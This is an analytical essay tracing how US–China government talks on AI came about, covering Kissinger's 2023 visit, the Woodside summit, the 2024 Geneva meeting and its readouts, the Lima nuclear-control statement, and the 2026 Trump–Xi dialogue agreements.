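| Binding limits on dangerous frontier models | Slower development; Singer and colleagues found no such limits by June 2025 |

The new organisation in Shanghai may well be the most expensive commitment China has actually made, but it is weak evidence that China fears AI, because a country can pay to host an international body in order to lead it. The laboratory's tests cost less but are better evidence of concern about safety, since they could show that Chinese models are dangerous.

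Beijing has been willing to restrict its AI companies for reasons other than extreme risks. Its 2023 chatbot rules, which came before Bletchley, require companies to assess their systems before release, mainly to keep them from producing politically sensitive content. The rules show that the state could impose tests for extreme risks if it chose to. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took this as a sign that regulation might follow.

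A year later, it was still uncertain how far Beijing would go. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference, wrote that China might restrict access to its open models. This would hurt Chinese developers with users abroad and depart from what Wu had asked for at Bletchley. The contributor could not tell whether the idea came from concern about alignment or a wish to stop Chinese know-how from leaking abroad.

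## Where did the idea of US–China government talks on AI come from?

Two weeks after Wu Zhaohui spoke at Bletchley Park, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside that their governments would hold talks on AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the preparation in a PBS interview, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026). He said he had held a series of high-level meetings with his Chinese counterpart, and "together we teed up for our two presidents a proposal" for talks on AI risk and safety.

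Sullivan's counterpart was Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, whom he had met in Vienna that May, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2023). Sullivan did not tell PBS which of them first suggested the talks, or when. The word "together" may be a courtesy. He told the Los Angeles Times in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese tend to see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap", so it seems more likely that he made the offer than that he received it.

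### From Woodside to Geneva

Sullivan and Wang met again in Bangkok in January 2024, the first high-level meeting between the two governments since the summit. The agenda covered AI, Taiwan, Ukraine, the Red Sea and the Korean peninsula. According to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*, Sullivan said afterwards that the AI dialogue could start within a few months. At the same event he said that Washington would keep updating its export controls as the technology changed, so Beijing knew before Geneva that the talks would not loosen the controls on chips.

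By May the governments had a loose agenda. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". An American official used nearly the same phrase, "respective areas of concern", in NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns* (2024). The similar wording suggests that diplomats had agreed on it in advance, and it allowed either side to raise whatever it liked. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who once worked on China policy in government, later called the meeting "diplomatically unprepared".

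### Kissinger in Beijing

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state who had helped to open US relations with Communist China in 1971, visited Beijing in July 2023. He met Wang on 19 July, and Caixin Global's *Kissinger Back in Beijing* (2023) reports that they discussed Taiwan, Ukraine and artificial intelligence. He met Xi the next day, and The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) reports that he warned Xi about the catastrophic risks of AI.

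The Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), does not mention AI. Most of it celebrates Kissinger's hundred-odd visits and the diplomacy of the 1970s, so the omission is weak evidence that AI wasn't discussed. It does record that Wang attended.

Kissinger had better access than any of the analysts, because he had discussed AI with the man who later prepared the proposal with Sullivan. It is less clear what, if anything, he told American officials about the conversation. If his warning mattered, it may have had more effect in Beijing, by making Xi and Wang more willing to accept a proposal that reached them through Sullivan.

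### The October article

On 13 October 2023, about a month before Woodside, *Foreign Affairs* published *The Path to AI Arms Control* by Kissinger and Graham Allison, a Harvard professor and former Pentagon official. Kissinger and Allison (2023) argued from nuclear history. The United States and the Soviet Union would each have liked a monopoly on the bomb, but once both had it, they found they shared some interests. Neither wanted other states to acquire it. Each could also suffer if terrorists or rogue officers obtained the other's weapons, so both benefited from comparing the methods they used to prevent that.

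Kissinger and Allison expected AI to create shared interests too, but they thought it would be harder to manage because private companies were building it, it was advancing too fast for decades of negotiation, and it was harder to count than missiles. They dismissed calls for a pause or a world authority because no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use against it. But only the United States and China could then train the most sophisticated models, which gave them a "narrow window of opportunity" to set guidelines.

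They proposed that Biden and Xi talk privately about AI around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in San Francisco that November. Each leader would explain his own view of the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting danger. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, modelled on track 2 talks, would prepare the next round.

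Biden and Xi met at the time and place that Kissinger and Allison had suggested, and they discussed AI. This is a closer match than anything in the British case, but some of it would have happened anyway. The San Francisco meeting was already scheduled, so anyone with an idea for the two leaders would have attached it to that date. The talks also differed from the proposal in that the governments sent officials instead of a group of scientists. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) names Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department as leaders of the American team.

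A month is also a short time to develop a summit proposal. If Sullivan and Wang developed theirs over several meetings, they may have started before the article appeared. Their plans could even have influenced the article. Kissinger and Allison wrote that they had held discussions with "key scientists in both governments", and people with such contacts sometimes publicly recommend what they have heard is already planned.

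The article contains almost nothing about Chinese opinion. Kissinger and Allison relied on China's capabilities and the Soviet precedent, apart from the remark about government scientists, which they offered as a reason to expect productive talks. They did not mention the Chinese professors who had signed the extinction statement in May. They reached the same conclusion as the engagement-oriented analysts, but their argument did not depend on what Chinese experts feared.

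Allison did not claim credit for the talks. Five months after the Geneva meeting, in his essay *The National Insecurity of AI* (Allison, 2024), he recommended the article as an introduction to the nuclear history. He then asked whether the United States and China should explore AI arms control at all, and replied to those who thought it futile. He did not mention Woodside or Geneva. The essay was a short set of impressions from a conference, so he may have had no room, but if he believed his article had produced the first government talks on AI, he had good reason to say so.

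### How an unofficial dialogue reaches a government

Several unofficial dialogues on AI were running before Woodside, and their members had been involved in such talks for longer than Kissinger had. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast conversation with Hass, R. David Edelman, a former official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said that officials rely on outsiders to work out where policies might overlap. Officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every question, he said, and governments keep "total deniability" if nothing comes of the ideas that outsiders explore.

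Participants in unofficial talks can inform their government most directly through briefings. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a second series of talks, which took up AI in about 2018 and met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva. Before the Thailand meeting, the American members met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices, and they planned to report back afterwards. One member said that former officials can also "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues.

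Ideas can also reach government when someone who has spent years in such talks takes a government job. The participants who spoke to DefenseScoop and Brookings had gone from government to the talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center before he joined the Thailand series in about 2020, and Hass and Edelman had both left government. Their careers explain why officials would talk to them, but don't show that anyone took the dialogue's ideas into the Biden White House.

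Finally, officials can reuse wording that the unofficial group has already tested on the other side. Participants in the Thailand series had worked on shared definitions, on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and then on standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents. Shanahan said that the two sides had talked past each other about what counted as an autonomous weapon until they put their definitions in print. The Americans also ran an exercise to show the Chinese members that broad principles would not be enough. In it, a fault in an algorithm caused one invented country's weapon to kill another's pilot. Neither country could convince the other that it was an accident unless it had already done a great deal of work on safety and transparency.

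None of this wording is recognisable in what the leaders agreed. The American readout of the Woodside summit contained one sentence on AI, which is too general to trace to anyone's draft, and the agenda announced for the Geneva talks listed no testing standards.

### Did the dialogues put AI on the list?

A former official who took part in the Thailand series told DefenseScoop anonymously that AI "probably wouldn't have been one of the seven things" agreed at the summit without track 2 dialogues. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders.

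The speaker is claiming that the meetings were necessary, which is plausible. A national security adviser preparing a summit wants items that will not embarrass the president, and five years of quiet meetings could show that Chinese experts would discuss AI and weapons without walking out. But the speaker was defending years of his or her own work, did not claim to have seen the summit list being drawn up, and spoke of "some degree of confidence". Edelman had as much reason to boast but claimed less. He said that participants in a track 2 dialogue can never claim more access than official talks have, and hoped only that the dialogue contributed better ideas than governments would otherwise have.

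Sullivan, who knew how the list came about, has not credited it to such dialogues. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) called them valuable and said they should continue, but that there was "no substitute" for governments talking directly.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian AI developer Cohere held their own talks with experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, and other outlets repeated its report. DailyAI noted that the big Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent, and that Google DeepMind was briefed but did not take part. Firstpost (2024) reported that the talks covered misinformation, among other subjects.

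Governments knew about these meetings, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. If that included the White House, Sullivan could have learned before Woodside that state-backed Chinese experts would discuss AI safety with American companies. In a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he said he had met the leaders of all the frontier AI laboratories, along with sceptics, investors and academics. So the companies had the opportunity to tell him. Even if he knew about the meetings, he may not have acted on what people said there.

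The dialogues that most plausibly influenced the government talks began years before ChatGPT and dealt mostly with military issues such as autonomous weapons, accidents and nuclear command. The researchers who studied Chinese fears of extinction or loss of control were only just entering this kind of diplomacy. The scientists' meeting at Ditchley took place in October 2023, and *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers of such events, came out on 31 October, two weeks before Woodside. Siddiqui and colleagues list Kissinger's conversation with Xi and the Ditchley statement alongside the official steps and say that unofficial diplomacy "further advanced" cooperation, but they don't show that either led to the Woodside agreement.

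### What the Biden administration said it wanted

Before the Geneva meeting, a senior official told reporters that "intense competition requires intense diplomacy" to reduce the risk of miscalculation and unintended conflict, and that this was particularly true of AI, NY1 reported. Officials ruled out technical collaboration in the same briefings. A second official, quoted by the South China Morning Post (2024), said efforts to win other countries over to the American approach to AI would be more credible if Washington was "seen as engaging seriously" with China on safety. Matt Clifford gave a similar reason for the British invitation, and neither reason required the engagement to succeed.

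Sullivan's own list of dangers, in his 2026 essay, is longer. He named terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, military systems that start a conflict by accident, and a market crash caused by automated trading. "Looking further ahead", he added a powerful AI system pursuing aims its makers had not intended. On the podcast he put existential questions in a separate category and called them "too imponderable at the moment", though he insisted he took them seriously. Sullivan therefore included the danger that most worried the Chinese signatories of the 2023 statements, but did not put it near the top of his list.

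Much of what Sullivan wrote resembles Kissinger and Allison's article. Like them, he compared the task with Cold War arms control, called the United States and China the only AI superpowers, and warned that algorithms are harder to count than missiles. But he wrote this more than two years after their article, and American strategists of every kind make the same Cold War comparison, so the resemblance is little evidence of what he was thinking in 2023.

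Sullivan based his account of Chinese views on his dealings with Chinese leaders. He told The Times that Xi and Wang had "a conviction" that the technology required some form of cooperation, but that they authorised the talks with much less urgency than the Americans felt. He also said that the Chinese found misalignment and loss of control "a bit abstract". He was recalling this in 2026, and what happened in Geneva may have affected his recollections. Even so, neither Sullivan nor the officials who briefed reporters cited the petitions, the Concordia report or any other published evidence about Chinese experts. Sullivan's staff may have read such work, but he prepared the proposal and could ask Wang directly whether Chinese officials were willing to talk, which was a better source than published work.

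Researchers may have influenced Sullivan's view of AI's dangers more than his view of China. He recalled that demonstrations of AI systems, starting early in his time in office, "definitely made an impression" on him.

### Would the talks have happened anyway?

Relations between the two countries were recovering in 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI. They had been at a low point since February, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. By July, when Kissinger arrived, diplomacy seemed "back on track", according to the BBC's *Xi Jinping meets Henry Kissinger as US seeks to defrost China ties*, and China had received several senior American officials within a few weeks. John Kerry, the American climate envoy, was in Beijing at the same time. The recovery peaked at Woodside, where the leaders also agreed to resume communication between their militaries.

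Leaders at a summit of that kind need things to announce. Talks on AI required no concessions from either side, since the leaders committed themselves only to a meeting. The thaw explains why an agreement was possible in November 2023 and would have been very unlikely in March, but not why AI was among the things announced.

The administration's fear of miscalculation is a fuller explanation. On the podcast, Sullivan described the general policy as "compete like hell" while keeping the competition from becoming a conflict. This clearly applied to AI, because faster military decisions leave less time to correct a mistake. Officials were already thinking this way before Kissinger's trip. The Japan Times (2023) reported in May that the Pentagon and the National Security Council saw the chip controls partly as arms control, which might slow China's military AI and leave time to "figure out some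 rules". Rules for both militaries would eventually have required talks with China.

Nuclear command may have been part of the plan from the start. In November 2024, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan wrote in his essay that this took "more than a year" to negotiate, which would mean the negotiations began before Woodside. A month later he told PBS that it took "nearly a year", which would mean they began afterwards. If the essay is right, the general AI talks may have grown out of a narrower nuclear proposal, or served as cover for one. When asked before the Geneva talks whether nuclear weapons would be the priority, an official said only that the talks would cover the full range of risks, according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

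Bletchley came too late to be the source of a proposal developed over several meetings, but it could have made the proposal easier to approve, because China and the United States had just endorsed the same text about catastrophic harm from AI. Six days before Woodside, Cuéllar called Bletchley a "major diplomatic breakthrough". Sullivan did not mention Bletchley to PBS or in his essay.

The thaw and the policy of managing competition seem enough to have produced some government talks on AI by 2024, even without the unofficial experts. Kissinger and Allison did propose talks in print, with a date and a place, but the only evidence that outsiders caused them is one anonymous participant's opinion and Kissinger's access to Xi and Wang. There is a stronger case that the dialogues made AI familiar enough as a subject to reach the leaders in November rather than a year or two later. Notes from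 Sullivan's meetings with Wang would show when AI first came up and who raised it. If it came up in Vienna in May, the idea predates both Kissinger's trip and the article.

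## What happened at the Geneva talks, and why was there no second round?

The talks that Biden and Xi had agreed to hold took place at a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024. The Japan Times (2024) reported that they lasted seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side. The two governments issued no joint statement, and two years later had not held another meeting of this kind.

### The delegations and what they wanted

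The American team came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Its leaders were Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. They chaired the meeting with Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

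The White House listed five other Chinese bodies as taking part. Four were parts of the government: the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates chatbots. The fifth was the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. Neither government listed its defence ministry.

Before the talks, a senior American official said they would focus on risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The Americans expected to exchange views on technical risks rather than reach an agreement. They also planned to complain about China's use of AI in its military and security services.

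Beijing wanted Washington to reverse its tightening limits on technology exports, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The Chinese delegation also proposed joint research and development projects and wanted a stronger role for the United Nations. American officials had already told reporters before the meeting that there would be no technical collaboration and that policies to protect American technology were "not up for negotiation", though the South China Morning Post reported that the officials were willing to open a channel for discussing those policies.

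The agenda announced before the talks left room for each government's own concerns, so each side knew the other would raise a grievance. The Chinese kept to that agenda when they brought up chips.

### The two readouts

The White House published its account the next day. The Chinese foreign ministry's North America department posted its own on social media, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy, translated it.

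| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the talks | AI risk and safety | Technological risks, global governance and other concerns |
| Aim for AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy systems | Beneficial, safe and fair technology |
| International rules | Continue building global consensus | A global framework, with the UN in the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions and pressure on China |
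| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the two presidents agreed |

The Chinese text contains slightly more common ground. The foreign ministry wrote that both sides recognised AI's risks as well as its opportunities, whereas the White House presented almost every view in its text as America's own. Geopolitechs still described the consensus as very limited.

The complaints are hard to assess from these texts. The Associated Press' *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* compared them and noted that the American spokeswoman did not say what kind of misuse she meant. It also pointed out that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States, so the Chinese passage on global governance was partly about who would write the rules.

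The Americans tried to discuss runaway AI at the talks, but neither government's readout mentioned loss of control, nuclear weapons, or how the Chinese responded.

### What participants said later

That information came out two years later, on 11 May 2026, when the Los Angeles Times published an account based on four people who had attended. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes that were "abruptly dashed", and that the Chinese treated worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned the conversation to export controls.

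The Times did not name the four or give their nationality, but it told the story from the American side. By the time they recalled the meeting, it had a reputation as a failure. Their high hopes don't fit well with the official briefings, in which the administration promised very little, although governments often lower expectations in public while hoping for more.

The Japan Times report, published nine days after the meeting, gives a warmer account, in which officials from both countries stressed that they wanted to prevent nightmares such as a nuclear war started by a computer. Both accounts can be true, because a government can take the familiar danger of a false alarm in a military computer seriously while doubting that a future AI system will escape its makers' control. In his January 2026 essay, Sullivan also judged the meeting less harshly than the four participants did. He conceded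 that it had produced no significant results, but wrote that the two sides had identified "critical areas of risk that required further work".

American officials disagree about why the Chinese were dismissive. Sullivan thought they were sincere, because China was focused on using AI in its economy and worried less about the extreme risks of the most advanced models. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubted that Beijing was as uninterested or as ignorant of the risks as it claimed. He told The Times that Chinese technologists watch American AI closely, and that China had fallen behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice.

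This disagreement matters for any later talks. If Sullivan is right, a frightening demonstration of what AI can do might change Chinese officials' minds. If Remler is right, they understood the danger in 2024 and decided it was more useful to talk about chips.

In the same report, Sullivan says the Chinese see American proposals of this kind as a "trap". Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries, gives Chinese reasons for this view. Some Chinese observers believe Washington asks for negotiations and limits when its technological lead is small, and turns to pressure when it is overwhelming. Some experts fear that joint tests of AI models would let Americans gather intelligence on Chinese companies. Others doubt that an American promise would survive Congress or a change of president.

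The author was describing opinion in 2026, so this isn't direct evidence of what Yang's delegation thought. But the export controls were already in force in 2024, and an official who saw them as an attempt to hold China back could easily have seen a safety proposal the same way.

### Did Beijing send the wrong people?

Scott Singer, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's work on Chinese AI, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the talks failed because Washington brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while Beijing brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), also calls the meeting a "mismatch". Geopolitechs reports that some Americans complained privately at the time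 that the Chinese delegation leaned heavily towards diplomats and general policy officials.

The list of agencies only partly supports this. The Cyberspace Administration had helped write China's chatbot rules, and the science ministry oversaw the expert committee on AI governance that included Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Officials from these bodies should have been able to explain how China registers and tests AI models.

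The presence of officials from the technical ministries does not show that they contributed much. Yang, whose job was managing relations with the United States, was the chairman, and his department wrote the readout. Neither government has published the technical officials' names or ranks, or said how much they spoke. If they were junior staff who mostly took notes, Singer's description is fair even though their ministries were on the list.

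Yang had limited authority. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore research school, described the officials on both sides as mid-level. Yang ranked below Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister China had sent to Bletchley, and could hardly have committed Chinese companies to new safety tests. But the party's foreign affairs office was also represented, and its head, Wang Yi, had arranged the talks with Sullivan. The delegation could therefore report to someone with real power.

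The phrase "technical experts" may also overstate the Americans' technical expertise. Chhabra and Center were policy officials who specialised in technology. Their delegation included the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, so a Chinese diplomat could have complained about those controls directly to the department responsible. MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but neither readout mentions the military, and American officials had announced a focus on advanced systems in general.

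It seems more likely that the delegations had different instructions than that Beijing sent the wrong experts by mistake. A government that cared most about chips would naturally put a diplomat in charge. If so, more engineers at a second meeting would have improved the discussion of testing, but they would still have answered to someone who wanted to talk about export controls.

Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, gave an account that supports this reading in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. He said Beijing at first gave the idea of AI talks "the cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about the export controls. By his account, it later agreed after realising that the world expected the two powers to show leadership and that talks had little downside. If those were its reasons, Beijing had no particular need for the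 talks to achieve anything.

### Chips for safety

Singer describes a trade he calls "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease its controls on advanced AI chips and Beijing would commit to stronger safety measures. He writes that the United States rejected such a deal in 2024. It is unclear how definite the offer was. The readouts don't mention one, and the published accounts of Geneva describe what China wanted from Washington in much more detail than what it would have done in return.

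Sullivan's general case for the controls explains why his administration would have refused. He argued in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution that advanced chips help a rival build weapons and gain an intelligence advantage. China's technology companies have deep ties to its military, so he saw no enforceable way to supply chips for one purpose and not another. A Chinese promise to test models for dangerous behaviour would not have answered this objection, because the military could still use a model that had been well tested.

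The two sides' concessions would also have been hard to match, because the United States could have measured the chips it gave up but not what it got in return. Once American companies had delivered the chips, Washington could not have taken them back, whereas Beijing could have quietly stopped applying its safety measures.

Supporters of engagement also reject the trade, but for a different reason. Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that AI safety is a complex, changing problem, so progress needs a "genuine and sustained desire" to solve it. A government that did the work only as a concession would do it badly. He writes that Washington should walk away if chips are all that Chinese officials want to discuss.

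This is convincing for research, where someone has to look for dangers nobody has yet described, but less so for simple rules. Chinese regulators already make companies test their chatbots for forbidden content, and the tests work whether or not the companies care about the purpose. Beijing could presumably enforce a test for help with biological weapons in the same way, even if it had adopted the rule only to get chips. Washington would still have had to find out whether Beijing was enforcing it.

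Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, is the best-known supporter of trading concessions on chip export controls for a safety pact. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that Washington should be willing to compromise on them because they failed to stop China from creating powerful AI, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Sullivan has pointed to a tension in such arguments, since people who say the controls threaten China often also say they don't work. If the controls make little difference, Washington would lose little by lifting them, but Beijing would have little reason to offer much in return. Mallaby's case is strongest if Beijing would value the end of a policy it considers hostile more than the chips themselves.

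An offer of chips may also win fewer concessions from China now than it would have in 2024. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved limited exports to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that Chinese regulators were stopping domestic companies from buying Nvidia's chips because they did not want to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

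### Were the talks worth holding?

The day after Woodside, before the details of the talks were known, The Washington Times (2023) reported that critics of the agreement said the administration must not trust China to keep any deal it made. Liz Truss had raised the same objection to the Bletchley invitation. It had even less force against the Geneva talks, because China made no promises there.

A more serious complaint, and an accurate one, is that Beijing used the meeting as a platform for attacking export controls. The Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) claimed that China was open to cooperation and that American "hegemony" was undermining it. But Beijing could make this argument without a special meeting. Sullivan told reporters that November that Chinese officials had raised their objections "at all levels", in public and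 in private, and Biden kept the controls.

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, worries more about leverage than publicity. He thinks Beijing sees America's wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help it close the gap in AI, Domino Theory reported. The Times cited China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's cybersecurity talks with Beijing as precedents. Both ended in agreements that Washington later thought had disadvantaged American companies. The Geneva talks do not fit this pattern, because the Americans had refused to negotiate over chips and held to that. McGuire does not oppose safety talks as long as they stay narrow and exclude export controls.

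The complaint that the talks lacked technical substance is the best supported, because it comes from people who attended or who spoke to those who did. In partial defence of the talks, seven hours is not long for two governments to explain their laws, air their grievances and compare testing methods.

A week after the meeting, RSIS defended it more broadly, arguing that neither government had aimed for concrete results and that a first meeting between hostile powers could set a precedent for further meetings that would reduce the risk of misunderstanding. *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) quotes Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who thought it "vitally important" for the two countries to begin frank discussions on safety.

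It would have been unreasonable to expect a treaty from a first meeting. But this defence of the Geneva talks depends on later meetings, and RSIS warned at the time that a second Trump administration might suspend them. Neither government followed the precedent for two years, so it mattered much less than its supporters had hoped, unless the talks led to something in some other way.

### The nuclear statement

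The best candidate for a result of the Geneva talks is a sentence from the last meeting between Biden and Xi, in Lima on 16 November 2024. In the White House version, both presidents endorsed keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan told reporters that day that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

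The sentence is narrower than some later descriptions of it. The Times wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) described the agreement similarly. Command and control includes the sensors that detect an attack and the networks that carry orders. The leaders affirmed only that a person should make the final decision, so either country could still use AI in those systems.

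It was not a binding agreement either. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already had its own reasons for keeping people in charge, and that diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The United States had made the same pledge on its own in 2022, and on the day of the Geneva talks Scharre had called it "a low bar" for agreement. Sullivan told reporters that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and that the long-term risk was that two nuclear powers would be unable to agree on anything in this area.

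Agreeing to the statement with Washington still put some distance between China and Russia, a close partner that had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, according to Sullivan's essay. Two months earlier, China had declined to sign the Seoul declaration on military AI, which included the same principle. When a reporter asked whether Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan replied only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now.

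The main evidence that Geneva contributed is that the White House introduced the leaders' remarks on AI as "building on a candid and constructive dialogue", apparently the Geneva talks, and on the two countries' support for each other's AI resolutions at the UN. If The Japan Times was right that both delegations wanted to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war, the Americans may also have learned from the meeting that Beijing was most likely to move on this subject. Within a week, RSIS proposed it as the next topic.

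But the timing suggests that Geneva was not the source. Sullivan has given two slightly different figures for how long the negotiations took, but both put the start before May 2024. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral on the eve of the talks noted that the State Department had already pressed China and Russia to match the American pledge. Neither country's defence ministry was on the lists for Geneva. The meeting may have helped a negotiation that Sullivan and Wang were conducting elsewhere, but the statement would probably have been possible without it.

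Sullivan later called the statement "a breaking of the seal". It is at least evidence against the idea that Beijing would agree to nothing on AI until Washington lifted its controls, because Xi complained about those controls at the same meeting in Lima, Biden defended them, and the two men still affirmed the statement. But the statement concerned a military danger that both governments had understood for decades. It did not address the risk of people losing control of an advanced AI system, which the American delegation had tried to raise in Geneva.

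### Why the talks lapsed

The newsletter article *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* reported at the time that neither government had said after Geneva whether or when they would meet again. Both seem to have intended to continue. China-US Focus reported that Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for digital policy, said in June 2024 that Washington was interested in further talks and suggested that the two sides could compare how they align advanced systems with human values. Bucknall and colleagues wrote that further dialogues were planned.

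The most common explanation for the lack of a second round is Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025. Sullivan told The Times that he had urged the incoming team to take up the dialogue, but that it "didn't seem particularly interested". Gewirtz said that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials mocked the whole idea of AI safety, which made talks on it impossible because the United States no longer wanted them.

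Both men served under Biden and have reason to blame his successor, but the Geopolitechs author, who did not serve under Biden, gives a similar account. According to that account, some people had expected the new White House to revive the dialogue, but the dialogue remained stalled while negotiations turned to chips and computing power. Unofficial talks between experts and companies continued.

The Biden administration had eight months between the Geneva talks and Trump's inauguration to hold a second meeting but did not, and there is no good public account of why. Disappointment with the first meeting may have made American officials less eager for another. With an election due in November, Beijing had little reason to negotiate with an administration that might soon be replaced. The United States was also pursuing safety work with other partners. In November 2024, the month of the Lima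 meeting, it hosted the new international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China, which had no such institute at the time.

The clearest refusal to continue the talks came from Washington. Chinese officials had shown little interest in the subject that mattered most to the Americans, but no official on either side has said publicly that Beijing refused a second round.

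## What brought Washington back to AI talks with Beijing in 2026?

When Donald Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026, his administration had gone sixteen months without government talks with China on AI. Before it took office, Jake Sullivan had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, and analysts had kept recommending talks since. In the five months after the trip, the government's behaviour changed much more than the advice had: the two presidents agreed to start talks, their officials met in New York, and the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

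### The agreements of May and September

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), released two days later, begins with their agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the American aim on CNBC, saying the two sides would discuss how to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported.

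Little more came out until 21 July, when the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would take place before Xi's state visit to Washington.

US and Chinese officials held the AI talks in New York on Sunday 20 September, during trade negotiations between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mainly about the trade talks, with one short sentence on AI at the end. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents, and that the talks did not cover chip controls.

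Bessent soon told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline, as Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reported. But on 24 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman would not confirm the hotline and told a reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026).

Both governments published the written agreement after the state visit. The White House released its text, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and the Chinese State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. Under the agreement, the two countries would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication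 channel" for incidents. Both texts refer to the "next exchange", so both governments seem to have counted the New York meeting as the first round. This was more than the Geneva talks had produced, since neither government had announced a second meeting after those.

The Chinese text uses "AI" wherever the American text uses "SI", for super intelligence. Trump prefers that term for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" covers more than hypothetical systems that surpass people at everything.

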